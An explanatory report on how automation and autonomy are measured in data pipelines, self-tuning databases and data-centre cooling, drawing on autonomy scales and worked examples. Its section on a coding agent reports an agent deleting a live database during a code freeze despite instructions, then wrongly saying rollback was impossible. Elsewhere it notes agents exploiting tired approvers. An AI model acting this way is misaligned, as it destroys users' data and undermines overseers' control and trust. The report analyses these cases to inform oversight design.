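# From automated data pipelines and retraining to autonomous AI systems

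## What data and training pipelines decide, and how autonomy is measured

A data and training pipeline is a chain of automated steps that takes in data, trains a model on it, tests the model and puts it into use. Banks use these pipelines to catch fraud, shops to forecast demand, and email companies to filter spam. People once made most of the decisions in them. An engineer chose how to store the data, an analyst noticed that a model was out of date, and a manager approved its replacement. Organisations have delegated more and more of these decisions to software.

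The software now ranges from databases that adjust their own settings to AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as code, files and other programs. Some of these agents help build new AI models. It is not obvious where along this range a tool that people direct becomes a system that acts without supervision. The answer bears on the worry that many small, reasonable acts of delegation could add up to a loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system and its effects.

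The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently carrying out a function that a person used to perform. By that definition, even a thermostat is automation. Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without a person's involvement, and measuring it requires knowing which decisions could be delegated to the system.

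### A spam filter that retrains every night

Suppose a company handles ten million emails a day, six million wanted and four million spam. A model gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and anything above a cut-off of 0.9 goes to the spam folder. Spammers keep changing their wording, so a filter that worked well in March does worse in June. Engineers use the term drift for a change in incoming data that makes a model trained on older data less accurate. The remedy is retraining, which means fitting the model again on new data to replace the version in use.

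At midnight the pipeline collects the day's messages and the evidence of whether each was spam, mostly customers' clicks on "report spam" and "not spam". It removes duplicates and messages it cannot read. At one o'clock it compares the day's mail with last week's to see whether a new model is worth the expense. If so, it requests processors from the company's computing cluster, where it competes with every other job, and trains a candidate. At three it runs the candidate on messages kept out of training and compares the results with those of the current filter. If the candidate is good enough, it goes live at four. If complaints then jump, the pipeline rolls back to the previous version.

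The night's work involves four kinds of decision. One is tuning the data flow, which means choosing what to keep, for how long, in what order, and how much at a time. These choices shape the model. For example, if the cleaning step discards every message in an alphabet it cannot read, the filter never learns to handle that alphabet. A second is retraining, including when to do it and how many weeks of mail to use.

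Governance covers tests, approvals and access rights. Its central part is the release test, which a new model or setting must pass before it takes effect, whether a person or a program carries it out. Suppose a candidate passes only if it misfiles no more than 0.1% of wanted mail. With six million wanted messages a day, that still allows up to 6,000 to be lost daily. Relaxing the limit to 0.2% allows up to 6,000 more, but might catch a lot more spam. Data alone cannot settle which limit is better, because someone has to decide how much extra spam is acceptable to avoid losing a wanted message.

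A scheduler's decision about how to allocate computing resources also affects the filter's quality. If the filter gets half its usual processors, training must either stop early or miss the four o'clock release.

Real projects involve more than this. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025) uses a list of tasks that runs from understanding what a business needs, through data preparation, modelling and evaluation, to deployment, with separate entries for acquiring data and designing its storage. It also cites an earlier survey's finding that model building is easier to automate than most of the other tasks because it is less open-ended and depends less on context. In the spam filter example, fitting the model every night is routine, but it is much harder to automate the decision about whether a newsletter that customers once signed up for, and now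 hate, counts as spam.

### The loop inside the pipeline

The standard description of software that runs other software comes from IBM. In October 2001 the company warned in a manifesto that computing systems, with applications of tens of millions of lines of code, were becoming too complicated for skilled people to install, tune and maintain. It proposed "autonomic computing", named after the autonomic nervous system, which controls heart rate and body temperature without conscious attention. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) described how it might work.

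They divide each self-managing unit into two parts. The managed element is the ordinary thing, such as a printer, a database or, here, the spam filter. The autonomic manager is the software that looks after it, and it does so in four steps around a shared store of knowledge:

1. Monitor. The manager counts complaints, the share of spam caught, and the load on the processors.
2. Analyse. It compares these figures with the usual ones and finds, say, that the filter caught 95% of spam yesterday against 98% last month.
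3. Plan. It chooses between retraining now, waiting another day and moving the cut-off.
4. Execute. It starts the training job, or changes the setting.

All four steps use the knowledge store, which contains past models, logs, and the policy that the filter may misdirect no more than 0.1% of wanted mail. After the last step, the manager measures the result of its action and starts again. With no person between the steps, this is a closed loop. A script that retrains the filter every midnight, whether or not it needs retraining, is also automated, but it can't correct errors because it doesn't measure results.

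A retraining loop can measure its own results and still be unreliable. For example, few customers look in their spam folder, so a wanted message that lands there rarely gets a "not spam" click. If the pipeline counts the missing click as evidence that the filter was right, it trains the next model on the filter's mistake.

Kephart and Chess illustrate the loop with an accounting system that determines that an upgrade is worthwhile and installs five new modules. Within minutes, its automatic tests find faulty output from three of them (an amount of $1,102.98 has become $102.98), and the system reverts to the old version. Another component reads the logs, identifies which of the three modules caused the problem, and sends a report to a software developer, who is the first person involved in the process.

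The two IBM researchers expected people to delegate to software in stages. It would first collect information for administrators, later suggest actions, and then, as "our faith" in it grew, make and carry out lower-level decisions, leaving people to make fewer, more general ones. They were proposing a research programme that they said would take many years, and they had no working system. But the order they predicted, from gathering to advising to acting, recurs in nearly every scale of autonomy.

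They also expected people to keep setting the goals, and they saw a danger in that. Self-management would reduce human mistakes in general but magnify the effect of any mistake in the goal, and such a mistake would be hard to trace because a policy acts on the system indirectly. For example, a spam filter told to minimise clicks on "report spam" could do so by hiding more mail of every sort, since customers cannot report what they never see. An attacker who could rewrite the policy would have the same magnified effect. Loops can also disturb each other. Kephart and Chess noted that when many components adapt at once, each one's environment consists largely of the others, nothing guarantees that they settle down, and researchers had already seen instability. Even with every program following its instructions, the email company's scheduler might take processors away from the filter, the weaker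 filter might draw more complaints, and the complaints might trigger more retraining and so more demand for processors.

### Scales of autonomy

Some measures of autonomy are specialised, such as the AI company Anthropic's scale from 0 to 5 for AI research tasks and the definitions in EU law, but the general scales are older and apply to any machine. The best known comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people operate remote vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. An operator at the surface sees poorly through cloudy water and may see things late, so it helps to let a computer handle short stretches of the work. Sheridan and Verplank defined ten levels for how much the computer handles. The table gives these levels in the simplified form that later writers use, with the nightly release of the spam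 filter as the example decision.

| Level | What the computer does | At the spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | An engineer compares filters by hand and installs one |
| 2 | Offers all the options | Software lists every candidate |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Software lists the best three |
| 4 | Suggests one | Software recommends a candidate |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Software installs it after the engineer clicks "approve" |
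| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | Software installs it at four unless the engineer objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Software installs it and sends a report |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Software installs it and keeps a log |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it decides to | Software installs it and chooses which problems to mention |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Software installs it, with no report and no way to object |

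The steps between levels are far from equal, so it would make no sense to average the level numbers. If an engineer doesn't respond, the old filter stays in place at level 5, but the new one takes effect at level 6. From level 7 to level 9, the machine's freedom to act stays the same and only the information the person receives decreases.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide Sheridan's earlier single scale of automation by function: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

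In a spam filter whose releases all need an engineer's approval, software gathers the mail and clicks, analyses each candidate version's results and installs the approved version, all on its own. Only the decision to release is shared with the engineer. A single number for the pipeline's overall autonomy can mislead, because it is accurate to say both that a person is in charge, judging by the least automated function, and that the pipeline runs itself, judging by the most automated one. Suppose the cleaning step starts to discard every message in Portuguese. The candidate is then neither trained nor tested on Portuguese, its scores look excellent, and the engineer approves it. She made the decision, but her approval could not catch a mistake made in an earlier, fully automated step.

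Measured autonomy depends as much on which decision is assessed as on which function. The engineer approves one release of the filter a day, while the filter sorts ten million messages that day without human approval.

These models predict people's behavior less well than their neatness suggests. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models built on theories of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions therefore differ from what is observed in practice. The levels are therefore better for describing an arrangement than for predicting whether it will be safe. One effect that recurs in this literature is that active controllers become passive monitors. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes this as a potentially problematic design choice, particularly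 when society still holds those people responsible for the outcome. Parasuraman and colleagues similarly note that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. For example, an engineer who used to build filters may now watch a dashboard, which is a different and perhaps harder job.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers the most useful recent scale for AI agents. It defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper compares these levels using the same model, tools, computer and request for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for a search term or a line of code. A collaborator splits the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. A consultant comments on the agent's plans and asks for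 changes, but may be unable to take control. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, lacks a password or reaches a consequential step. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

An approver can provide less oversight than the role suggests. Feng and colleagues worry that users will lose interest and approve everything, and that a misaligned agent, one whose objective conflicts with the user's, could exploit their boredom to get riskier steps approved. They also allow the "user" to be another AI system, so an agent can have an approver, and sit at the fourth level of five, without any human looking at what it does.

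Their method for measuring autonomy partly mixes it with capability, although they set out to treat the two separately. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches the required success rate, it counts as a fifth-level agent. If it fails, the evaluator adds approvals, then consultation, and so on, until it succeeds. The least involvement it needs to succeed determines its level. The test does reflect design, because an agent built to wait for approval will stall in the first round. But an agent that fails alone because it is incompetent can receive the same level as a highly competent one that stops to ask.

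Testini and colleagues found that most evaluations of AI in data science cover either assistants that follow a person's steps or agents that work entirely alone, and omit the mixed arrangements in between, which they consider more realistic.

### Ability and permission

Calling a system an "agent" tells readers little about its autonomy. According to Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, the term still has no standard definition, and the systems it describes differ on five dimensions: autonomy, interaction with an environment, learning, goal-directed behaviour and consistency over time. A system can score high on one and low on another. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that has a great deal of autonomy but almost no power, because it works through large volumes of sums all day unsupervised and its only tool is a calculator.

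Human organisations already distinguish between what people can do and what they are allowed to do. A junior doctor may be able to perform an operation and still need a consultant's permission. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the oil company ExxonMobil, applies the same idea to AI agents by giving each one two ratings. The capability rating runs from C1, for a model that recognises patterns when called, to C5, for a system that can run a whole operation and adapt as it goes. The rating for allowed autonomy runs from A1 to A5. At A1 a person starts every action, at A2 the agent only advises, and at A3 it acts under supervision. At A4 people set goals and limits but no longer approve individual steps, and at A5 they write policies and leave the agent to operate within them.

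An agent's capability level limits its autonomy level, so a C4 agent can have at most A4 autonomy. The reviewers start at the highest level allowed and move down one level at a time until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the agent goes back for redesign.

The company applies the procedure to one of its own data-pipeline systems. The system's agents look for gaps in drilling-sensor data, read the logs to find the cause, and start "backfill" jobs, which reprocess past data to fill the gaps. A user can tell the system to find and fix the gaps, and it will plan and carry out the whole sequence. The team rates each component at C3 but the combination at C4, because only the combined system can pursue a compound goal. They nevertheless hold it at A3 because an ungoverned backfill job could corrupt data that other pipelines depend on, lower data quality unnoticed, or waste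 a lot of computing power. A second system, which helps engineers interpret some 20,000 oil-field reports a year, could operate at A3 but stays at A2 because installing the wrong equipment down a well is irreversible.

In the first case, Zheng and colleagues justify A3 partly by noting that the repairs are reversible, yet they list "silent" damage to data quality among the risks. Both can be true, but a team can reverse a backfill job only once it knows the job went wrong, so reversibility is worth little without detection. The definition of A3 is also looser than its nickname, "eyes on", suggests. An action must have a person's approval, be reversible, or have some other safeguard, so two agents can both be rated A3 even if only one of them ever waits for a human decision. The evidence for the framework is thin so far, consisting of two deployments that the company rated itself. The team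 leaves for later the question of whether ratings are consistent across applications.

Separating capability from permission still seems right, because capability can rise whenever a supplier releases a better model, without any decision by the company. Permission should change only when someone changes it. If one number represents both, a software upgrade also expands what the system is allowed to do.

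Listing an agent as "A3" in a register does not keep the agent at A3, because an agent with the technical means to start a backfill job can start it whether or not a person has approved it. The ExxonMobil team therefore built a system that passes the user's identity with each request through to the tool that carries it out, caps the number of times an agent can loop, and records the agents' actions in a log that nobody can edit. How well an approval requirement limits an agent depends on controls like these and on how much thought an approval takes. Feng and colleagues point out that if a user can unlock a risky action with one simple approval, an agent that needs the approval is about as dangerous as one that does not.

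### Five questions for any automated system

The scales overlap, but each leaves something out, and none fits a database, a cooling plant and a coding agent equally well. The five questions below condense the scales into a form that does, so that such cases can be compared. None of the researchers above proposes these questions as a list.

1. Who sets the goal and the limits?
2. What starts an action?
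3. Who approves it?
4. Can the system change its own goal, tests or powers?
5. Can a person stop the action and reverse it in time?

The goal comes first because IBM warned that self-management magnifies mistakes in the goal. Agents also differ in what starts an action. At the lowest levels of both Feng's scale and Zheng's, an agent waits for a person to call on it, while other agents run on a schedule or in response to a measurement. On the ten-level ladder, the main dividing line is whether a person must approve an action.

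The scales focus least on whether a system can change its own goal, tests or powers, which they mostly treat as given. Feng and colleagues come closest to addressing this by proposing certificates that would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to apply again. This rule makes sense only if the rating applies to the agent together with its powers. An agent that acquired tools by itself would invalidate its certificate without anyone having applied for a new one.

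The last question is about supervision, meaning a person's ability to notice, stop and reverse what a system does in time to matter. An off switch helps only with stopping the system. Feng and colleagues point out that an observer also needs effective monitoring tools to detect when to use the switch.

In one version of the spam filter, an engineer approves each release when she arrives at nine in the morning. In the other, software applies the release test and installs the new filter at four.

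| Question | Engineer approves | Software approves |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal and limits? | The product team, including the 0.1% limit | The same |
| What starts an action? | The clock and a measured change in the mail | The same |
| Who approves a release? | The engineer | The release test |
| Can the system change its goal, tests or powers? | No | No |
| Can a person stop and reverse it in time? | Before release, if she sees the problem; afterwards by rollback | Only after release, and software may act first |

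The two versions differ directly only in who approves a release, which also changes when it happens. Which version is safer depends on what goes wrong. Suppose a candidate passes the test but misfiles 2% of wanted messages because the mail has changed in a way the test did not cover. If wanted mail arrives evenly at 250,000 messages an hour, the filter misfiles 5,000 of them every hour. If the software approves the release at four and nobody notices until nine, the total is 25,000. An engineer who read a sample of the misfiled messages before approving would have prevented all of these errors. But if the automatic version also monitors how often customers retrieve mail from their spam folders, and rolls back within ten minutes, the total is about 830. If an engineer approves the same candidate at nine after glancing at the summary, then goes into a two-hour meeting, the filter misfiles 10,000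 messages.

Waiting for her can also let spam through. If a new campaign gets 20,000 messages an hour past the old filter, customers receive 100,000 of them in the five hours between four and nine.

So the value of the engineer's approval depends on whether she looks at anything that the release test does not. If her screen shows the same two percentages that the software would check, and she has clicked "approve" on 300 mornings in a row, she adds little beyond a delay and someone to hold responsible. Releases still need her approval, though, so nothing new goes live on a day when she is ill. In either version, the company cannot fully undo a bad release. A rollback restores yesterday's filter, and a careful company can move the lost messages back to the inbox, but a customer may already have missed a job interview because the invitation was in the wrong folder.

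Suppose spam gets harder to recognise and candidates fail the release test five nights running. A manager, tired of the alerts, lets the software relax the 0.1% limit "when necessary". The model, the schedule and the approval step stay the same, and the dashboard shows a pass every morning. But the software now sets part of its own test, and it decides how many lost invoices the company will accept.

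## Databases that tune themselves

Before the spam filter can retrain at night, its pipeline has to fetch the day's mail from a database. That could take seconds or hours, depending on how well the database is tuned. Tuning changes how a database stores and finds its data without changing the data itself. Administrators once did all of this by hand, but software now does much of it. The manager let the spam filter relax its own test, but tuning software usually lacks that power.

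### What there is to tune

A database index works like the index at the back of a book. Suppose a table holds three billion messages and the pipeline needs those that arrived yesterday. Without an index, the database reads all three billion rows. An index on the arrival date lets it go straight to yesterday's messages. However, the database must update the index whenever a message arrives, and the index takes up storage.

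Memory settings determine, for example, how much recently used data the database keeps in fast memory and how much room it leaves for sorting. Data layout is how a table is physically arranged. A row layout keeps all the details of one message together, which suits a customer opening an email. A column layout keeps all the dates together and all the senders together, which suits a report that counts spam by month, because the report can skip the columns it doesn't need. *Self-Driving Database Management Systems* (Pavlo, Angulo and colleagues, 2017) lists other options, such as splitting a table into parts, moving data to faster or slower storage, and adding machines.

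Nearly all of these changes leave query results the same. A badly chosen index can make the mail service very slow, but it can't lose a message. Some settings, however, can put data at risk. Many databases can confirm a write before it reaches the disk, which is faster, but a power cut at the wrong moment then destroys data that a customer believes is safe. Software that optimises only for speed would turn this setting on, so someone has to block the software from changing it.

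### From advice to self-driving

People built "self-adaptive" databases in the 1970s, according to Andy Pavlo, a database researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. He told TDWI (2021), a training organisation for data professionals, that they concentrated on choosing indexes.

Commercial products began by giving advice. Microsoft released its Index Tuning Wizard in 1998, according to *Data Tuning Advisor Algorithms*, and later versions take a sample of queries along with limits such as the maximum storage and the minimum improvement. Building every possible index to see which ones help would take far too long, so tuners use the optimizer, the part of a database that picks a method for running each query. *Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning* (Wu, Dutt and colleagues, 2025) explains that the tuner describes an index that does not exist, and the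 optimizer estimates how much work the query would take if it did. An administrator then reads the suggestions, chooses among them, and builds the indexes when the database is less busy. This is about level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's ladder.

In 2017, Pavlo and his co-authors criticised such tools for sitting outside the database, reacting only after problems had happened, and each dealing with only one aspect of tuning. The tools were also designed for expert operators, whom many organisations do not have. The team's alternative, a database called Peloton, has IBM's loop of monitoring, analysis, planning and execution built in, and adds a forecast.

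Peloton records each query with the resources it uses, and groups similar queries. Neural networks predict how many queries of each group will arrive over the next hour or the next day. A planner then searches for the sequence of changes that would most reduce latency, the time queries take. It accounts for the slowdown each change would cause while under way, and discards any change that would exceed a memory limit. It carries out only the first change, measures the result and plans again. Suppose an email company's customers read mail by day and the company runs reports at night. Early in the evening, the planner might plan to move old messages into a column layout and then add an index. If the reports already ran fast enough after the first step, it could drop the second.

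The initial results were promising but narrow. Pavlo and colleagues trained the forecasting networks on three weeks of traffic from a discussion website and tested them on the rest of the month. The error rate was 11.3% for forecasts an hour ahead and 13.2% for forecasts a day ahead. In a simulation that alternated short transactions by day with long analytical queries by night, Peloton adjusted its layout to suit each. The simulation tested only one of the many kinds of action on the team's list.

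Peloton's designers also planned for administrators who distrust "intelligent" software, which they put down to years of frustration with it. Peloton could explain its choices, for example by pointing to a past period when a similar index had helped. An administrator could override it, and it would not be allowed to reverse the override. However, it might require an expiry date for the administrator's change, after which it could remove the change if a better one existed. The expiry date was meant to stop people from making bad decisions permanent, but it also makes the software's judgement the default.

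CMU's *Advanced Database Systems Self-Driving Database Management* (2019), a set of lecture slides from Pavlo's university, arranges database autonomy in six levels.

| Level | Name | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | People make the changes |
| 1 | Assistant | Software suggests changes |
| 2 | Mixed management | People and software manage the database together |
| 3 | Local optimizations | Parts of the database tune themselves, without higher-level coordination |
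| 4 | Direct optimizations | People give general direction and hints, and the system can tell when it needs their help |
| 5 | Self-driving | The database deploys, configures and tunes itself without human intervention |

The scale measures coordination as well as human involvement. At level 3, one component might add an index while another cuts the memory that the index needs, much as the email company's scheduler and filter interfered with each other. Level 4 also includes recognising when to ask, an ability that most scales of autonomy leave out.

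In *Database and Data Analytic Systems*, Pavlo (2018) predicted that truly autonomous databases would be achievable within a decade. He criticized Oracle's product, already sold as self-driving, for only reacting to problems. A few years later, *Make Your Database System Dream of Electric Sheep*, by Pavlo, Butrovich and colleagues, still described such a database as "yet to come".

### Automatic indexing at Microsoft

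Microsoft automated a much smaller part of the job, indexing, for a very large number of customers of Azure SQL Database, a service that runs databases on Microsoft's own machines. *Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* (Das, Grbic et al., 2019) describes the automatic indexing system, which had by then been generally available for more than two years. The system produced index recommendations for every database, applied them automatically in a large fraction of cases, and had significantly improved the performance of hundreds of thousands of databases.

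The database engine records missing indexes that would have helped a query, and the service draws its candidates from these records, as SQLShack, a site for database administrators, explains. The service also learns from other customers' databases. In *AI Meets AI*, Ding, Das and colleagues (2019) used records of past queries to improve on the optimizer's estimates. According to Microsoft's documentation, the service does not recommend indexes that would fill a database beyond 90% of its maximum size, or indexes for tables larger than 10 GB.

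If the customer has switched on automatic creation, the service waits until the processors and disks are quiet and then builds the index. *Performance Tuning* (2019), by the database consultancy Brent Ozar Unlimited, tested this on a copy of data from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, running 20 simultaneous streams of deliberately bad queries for a day. The script that Azure used to build an index had a low "deadlock priority", so if the build and a customer's query each blocked the other, the database would cancel the build rather than the query. But if the processors and disks merely become busy again during a build, the service does not pause or cancel it.

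The service then compares the affected queries' performance before and after adding the index. This takes from 30 minutes to 72 hours, and longer for queries that run less often. The same query may take 80 milliseconds on one run and 120 on the next just because the machine is busier, so the comparison needs many runs. A query that runs 1,000 times an hour soon gives a reliable average, but one that runs once a day gives at most three measurements in 72 hours, which is hardly enough to tell a small improvement from luck.

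The service removes the index immediately if it detects a slowdown at any point, and also removes it if performance shows no significant improvement. This protection depends on how the customer applies the recommendation. According to SQLPerformance's *Automatic Index Management in Azure SQL Database* (2018), an administrator who clicks "Apply" in Microsoft's web portal gets the same validation and rollback as the fully automatic version, but one who copies the recommended command and runs it personally gets neither. A person makes the decision in both cases, but running the command personally is riskier than full automation.

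### When an index stops paying

Suppose an online shop adds an index that saves 40 milliseconds on each of 10,000 reads an hour, or 400 seconds in total. The shop also makes 50,000 writes an hour, and updating the index adds 2 milliseconds to each, or 100 seconds in total. The index therefore saves a net 300 seconds of database time every hour. If writes rise to 250,000 an hour during a sale, updating the index takes 500 seconds an hour, 100 more than it saves on reads. Above 200,000 writes an hour, the index adds more time than it saves, and the shop should remove it.

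It is easier to predict how much an index will speed up reads than how much it will slow down writes. According to SQLPerformance, the service can measure the effect on writes only after it has created the index. If the sale begins during validation, the service can detect the slowdown and remove the index. If the sale begins a month later, the rules are less helpful, because the option for dropping indexes covers only duplicates and those that no query has used for 90 days. The shop's index isn't a duplicate, and customers use it 10,000 times an hour, so under these rules it stays in place and slows the shop down until a person notices.

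The 90-day rule can also cause the opposite problem, the loss of an index that is still needed. A report that an accountant runs once a year may depend on an index that looks useless for the other eleven months. The service never drops a "unique" index, though, because it also prevents bad data, such as two customers with the same account number.

Even the sum of 300 seconds depends on the judgement that a second's delay to someone paying at the checkout matters as much as a second's delay in an overnight stock report. A shop that loses customers when its checkout is slow might reject the index despite the net saving. Peloton's designers therefore let administrators give hints about which kind of work matters more.

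### Scale, speed and mistakes

Azure's service had to revert about 11% of the indexes it created because they slowed queries down, according to Wu and colleagues, who cite 2019 work by Das and colleagues. This seems like a lot for a mature product, but the service had already waited for a quiet period and could undo each index. The validation step is essential, because relying on the estimates alone would have left those indexes in place.

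Most of the errors occur because the optimizer badly underestimates the number of rows. To combine two tables, a database can take each row of the first and look up its match in the second. If a lookup takes a tenth of a millisecond, ten rows take one millisecond and a million rows take 100 seconds. With a new index, the optimizer expects each lookup to be quick, so it may choose this method when there are far more rows than it estimated. The query then runs slower than it did without the index, even though the index works as designed.

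Wu and colleagues also ran an index tuner on 724 queries from 14 benchmark and real databases. Total running time fell from 5.44 hours to 2.88, but 46 of the queries got significantly slower. On one company's database, 4 of 21 queries slowed significantly, and the whole set took 17% longer than before. Because tuning can slow down one database even when it reduces the total running time, the service has to check each database separately. The researchers found that machine-learned detectors of such slowdowns worked poorly on databases that were not in their training data, and that a simpler detector built to spot the slow lookups did better. They also call it naive to revert every recommended index when one query slows down, since the optimizer could instead be told not to use the problematic index for that query.

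The main argument for letting software do this anyway is the number of databases. Microsoft describes a customer called SnelStart, which had about 28,000 databases, one for each business it served. Over two months, the service made 262 changes to 210 of them, and over 99% needed no changes. An administrator spending ten minutes on each database would need more than 4,600 hours to check them all once, so automation did not take this task from employees, who could not have done it before.

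The loop has also become faster. An earlier update by Microsoft cut the time to produce new recommendations from about seven days to 18 hours, the time to implement three recommendations from roughly nine days to one, and the time to reverse a bad change from about 12 hours to one hour or less. Administrators now have much less time to notice an unwelcome change before it happens, but a bad index does harm for an hour instead of half a day. That seems a good exchange for changes this easy to undo.

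Database tuning has been delegated to software one task at a time. Customers can switch index creation, index removal and plan correction on or off separately, for one database or for every database on a server. Plan correction returns a query to the last method that worked well. Visual Studio Magazine (2017) reported that Microsoft had begun to enable automatic tuning by default, but Azure SQL Database now has plan correction on by default and index creation and removal off, so customers have to turn those on themselves. In SQL database in Fabric, a separate Microsoft product, index creation is on by default. In March 2026 Microsoft announced a preview of automatic index compaction, which tidies partly empty storage pages in the background and replaces maintenance jobs that administrators used to schedule.

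Microsoft keeps tuning history for 21 days unless the customer arranges to store it elsewhere. An administrator who investigates after a month can still identify an automatically created index, because the database marks it as such, but the record of why it was created may be gone.

### An agent with access to the live database

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which wrote and ran code from his instructions in ordinary language. Lemkin posted on X that the agent had deleted the application's live database during a code freeze, when he had told it to change nothing without permission. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. By his account, the agent then told him that a rollback could not recover the data, but he tried one and it worked.

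Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, and called this unacceptable. He wrote that the company had started to separate development databases from live ones automatically and was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code. Lemkin also published messages in which the agent said it had ignored his instructions and panicked. A language model generates such an explanation after the fact, when asked, so it's poor evidence of what caused the deletion. The agent's permissions are more informative, because the freeze was only an instruction in the conversation and the agent could still delete the data.

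An agent like this differs from an automatic indexer on each of the five questions.

| Question | Azure's automatic indexing | Coding agent with full access to a live database |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal and limits? | Microsoft sets the test and the limits; the customer chooses which kinds of change to allow | The user, in words; only the account's permissions are binding |
| What starts an action? | Recorded queries, then a quiet period | A user's request, then each step of the agent's own plan |
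| Who approves it? | The customer, in advance, for a kind of change; software then checks each result | The user, if the product forces the agent to wait; otherwise nobody |
| Can the system change its goal, tests or powers? | The tuning options do not include this | Possibly, if it can edit tests or grant permissions |
| Can a person stop and reverse it in time? | Usually, by dropping or rebuilding an index, although the service will not interrupt a build | Only if someone notices, and a recent backup exists that the agent cannot delete |

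The indexer can do so few things that a user can approve them all in advance. Someone who turns on index creation knows roughly the worst that can happen, which is a slow database and some wasted storage. Permission to run any command, however, covers both correcting a spelling mistake and deleting every customer record. Nobody can review all the possible commands beforehand, so the user must approve them one at a time, limit the account or trust the agent's judgement. Users who have to approve every command get tired and start clicking "yes" to everything.

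Open-ended actions also make the result harder to check. The indexer checks a change by comparing how fast the same queries run before and after it. There is no such measurement for an agent told to "clean up the customer records". If the table ends up with 40,000 fewer rows, the agent could have removed duplicates or real customers. The agent could write a test, but if it used the wrong definition of a duplicate, its test will probably use the same one.

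Changes also become harder to reverse. Dropping a new index undoes the change without affecting orders placed in the meantime. Restoring last night's backup brings back the deleted customers but removes today's orders, unless the company has also kept a log of every change since. A backup also can't undo any emails the agent sent or refunds it issued based on the wrong records.

An agent could still be useful for this work. Peloton's designers excluded permissions, data cleaning and version control because these need information from outside the database, and a language model can read some of that information. For example, it might find a note explaining that an index unused since January supports the yearly tax report, and keep the index. A rule that drops indexes after 90 days without use would delete it.

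Early tests of language models for choosing indexes have had promising results. Most of these tests used public benchmarks that were probably in the models' training data, and compared the models with tools for the free database PostgreSQL but not with commercial tuners like Microsoft's. Company databases also tend to have more complicated queries and many indexes that people have added by hand. Good scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a model can improve a company's database.

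However, a model can choose indexes without being able to delete tables. It could submit its suggestions to a service like Azure's, which would build each index at a quiet time, measure the effect and remove the index if it did not help. The five answers would then be nearly the same as for ordinary automatic indexing, however capable the model was. Giving the model a database login that can create and drop indexes directly would be a larger step than it appears, because the model could probably then also drop the unique index that keeps two customers from sharing an account number.

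## Google's data centres: cooling and computing capacity under software control

Google lets software control the cooling in its data centres and decide how much memory and processor time each program may use and which machine it runs on. A cooling controller, a program called Autopilot, and a scheduling rule written by an AI agent called AlphaEvolve do this work within limits that people set. The cooling controller has to act sooner than Microsoft's indexing service, which can spend up to three days checking whether a new index helped, because servers produce heat continuously.

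### Cooling advice in 2016, cooling control in 2018

A large cooling plant moves heat from the servers into water and then outdoors. Chillers refrigerate the water, pumps circulate it, and cooling towers release the heat by evaporation. Operators control the plant by choosing setpoints, which are targets, such as a water temperature, for each machine to maintain. The setpoints affect each other. For example, running the towers harder uses more electricity but sends colder water to the chillers, which then use less electricity. The best combination changes with the weather and the load, so nobody can write a rule for every case.

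DeepMind, an AI company that Google owns, first used its software to advise data centre operators on cooling. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016), published in July 2016, described neural networks trained on readings from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a building's total energy use to the energy its computers use. Two other groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the software could avoid recommending anything that would break an operating limit. Operators vetted the recommendations and applied them by hand, which is about level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's ladder.

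In a test at a live data centre, following the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. This reduced the PUE overhead, which is the energy used by everything except the computers, by 15%. For example, if the computers use 100 units of energy and everything else uses 12, including 4.5 for cooling, the PUE is 1.12. Cutting cooling by 40% then saves 1.8 units, which is 15% of the overhead but only 1.6% of the building's total.

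Operators told DeepMind that they had learned from the system, for instance to spread the cooling load across more equipment. But they found that the recommendations took too much effort and supervision to carry out, and asked whether they could get similar savings without implementing them by hand. In August 2018, Gamble and Gao announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the software now controlled the cooling directly in several Google data centres.

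Every five minutes, the software takes a snapshot of the sensor readings and predicts how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use. It picks the combination that should use the least energy within the safety limits and sends it to the data centre, where a local control system checks it and puts it into effect. This happens 288 times a day, far too often for an operator to think about each action. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards:

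- The software estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
- The software checks its chosen action against the operators' limits, and the local control system then checks it against its own.
- Continuous monitoring looks for violations of the safety limits.
- After a violation, the plant automatically switches to a neutral state.
- Each switch is gradual, so that the equipment does not have to change suddenly.
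- The software, which runs in the cloud, stays in constant communication with the plant.
- The rules that conventionally run such plants remain available as a backup.
- Operators can override any action or leave AI control at any time.

When an operator turns off AI control, the old rules take over as a backup, which makes the override more useful. A tired operator might put off using it if that meant running the plant by hand. The operator still has to notice a problem that the automatic checks have missed.

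### Choosing the cheapest safe action

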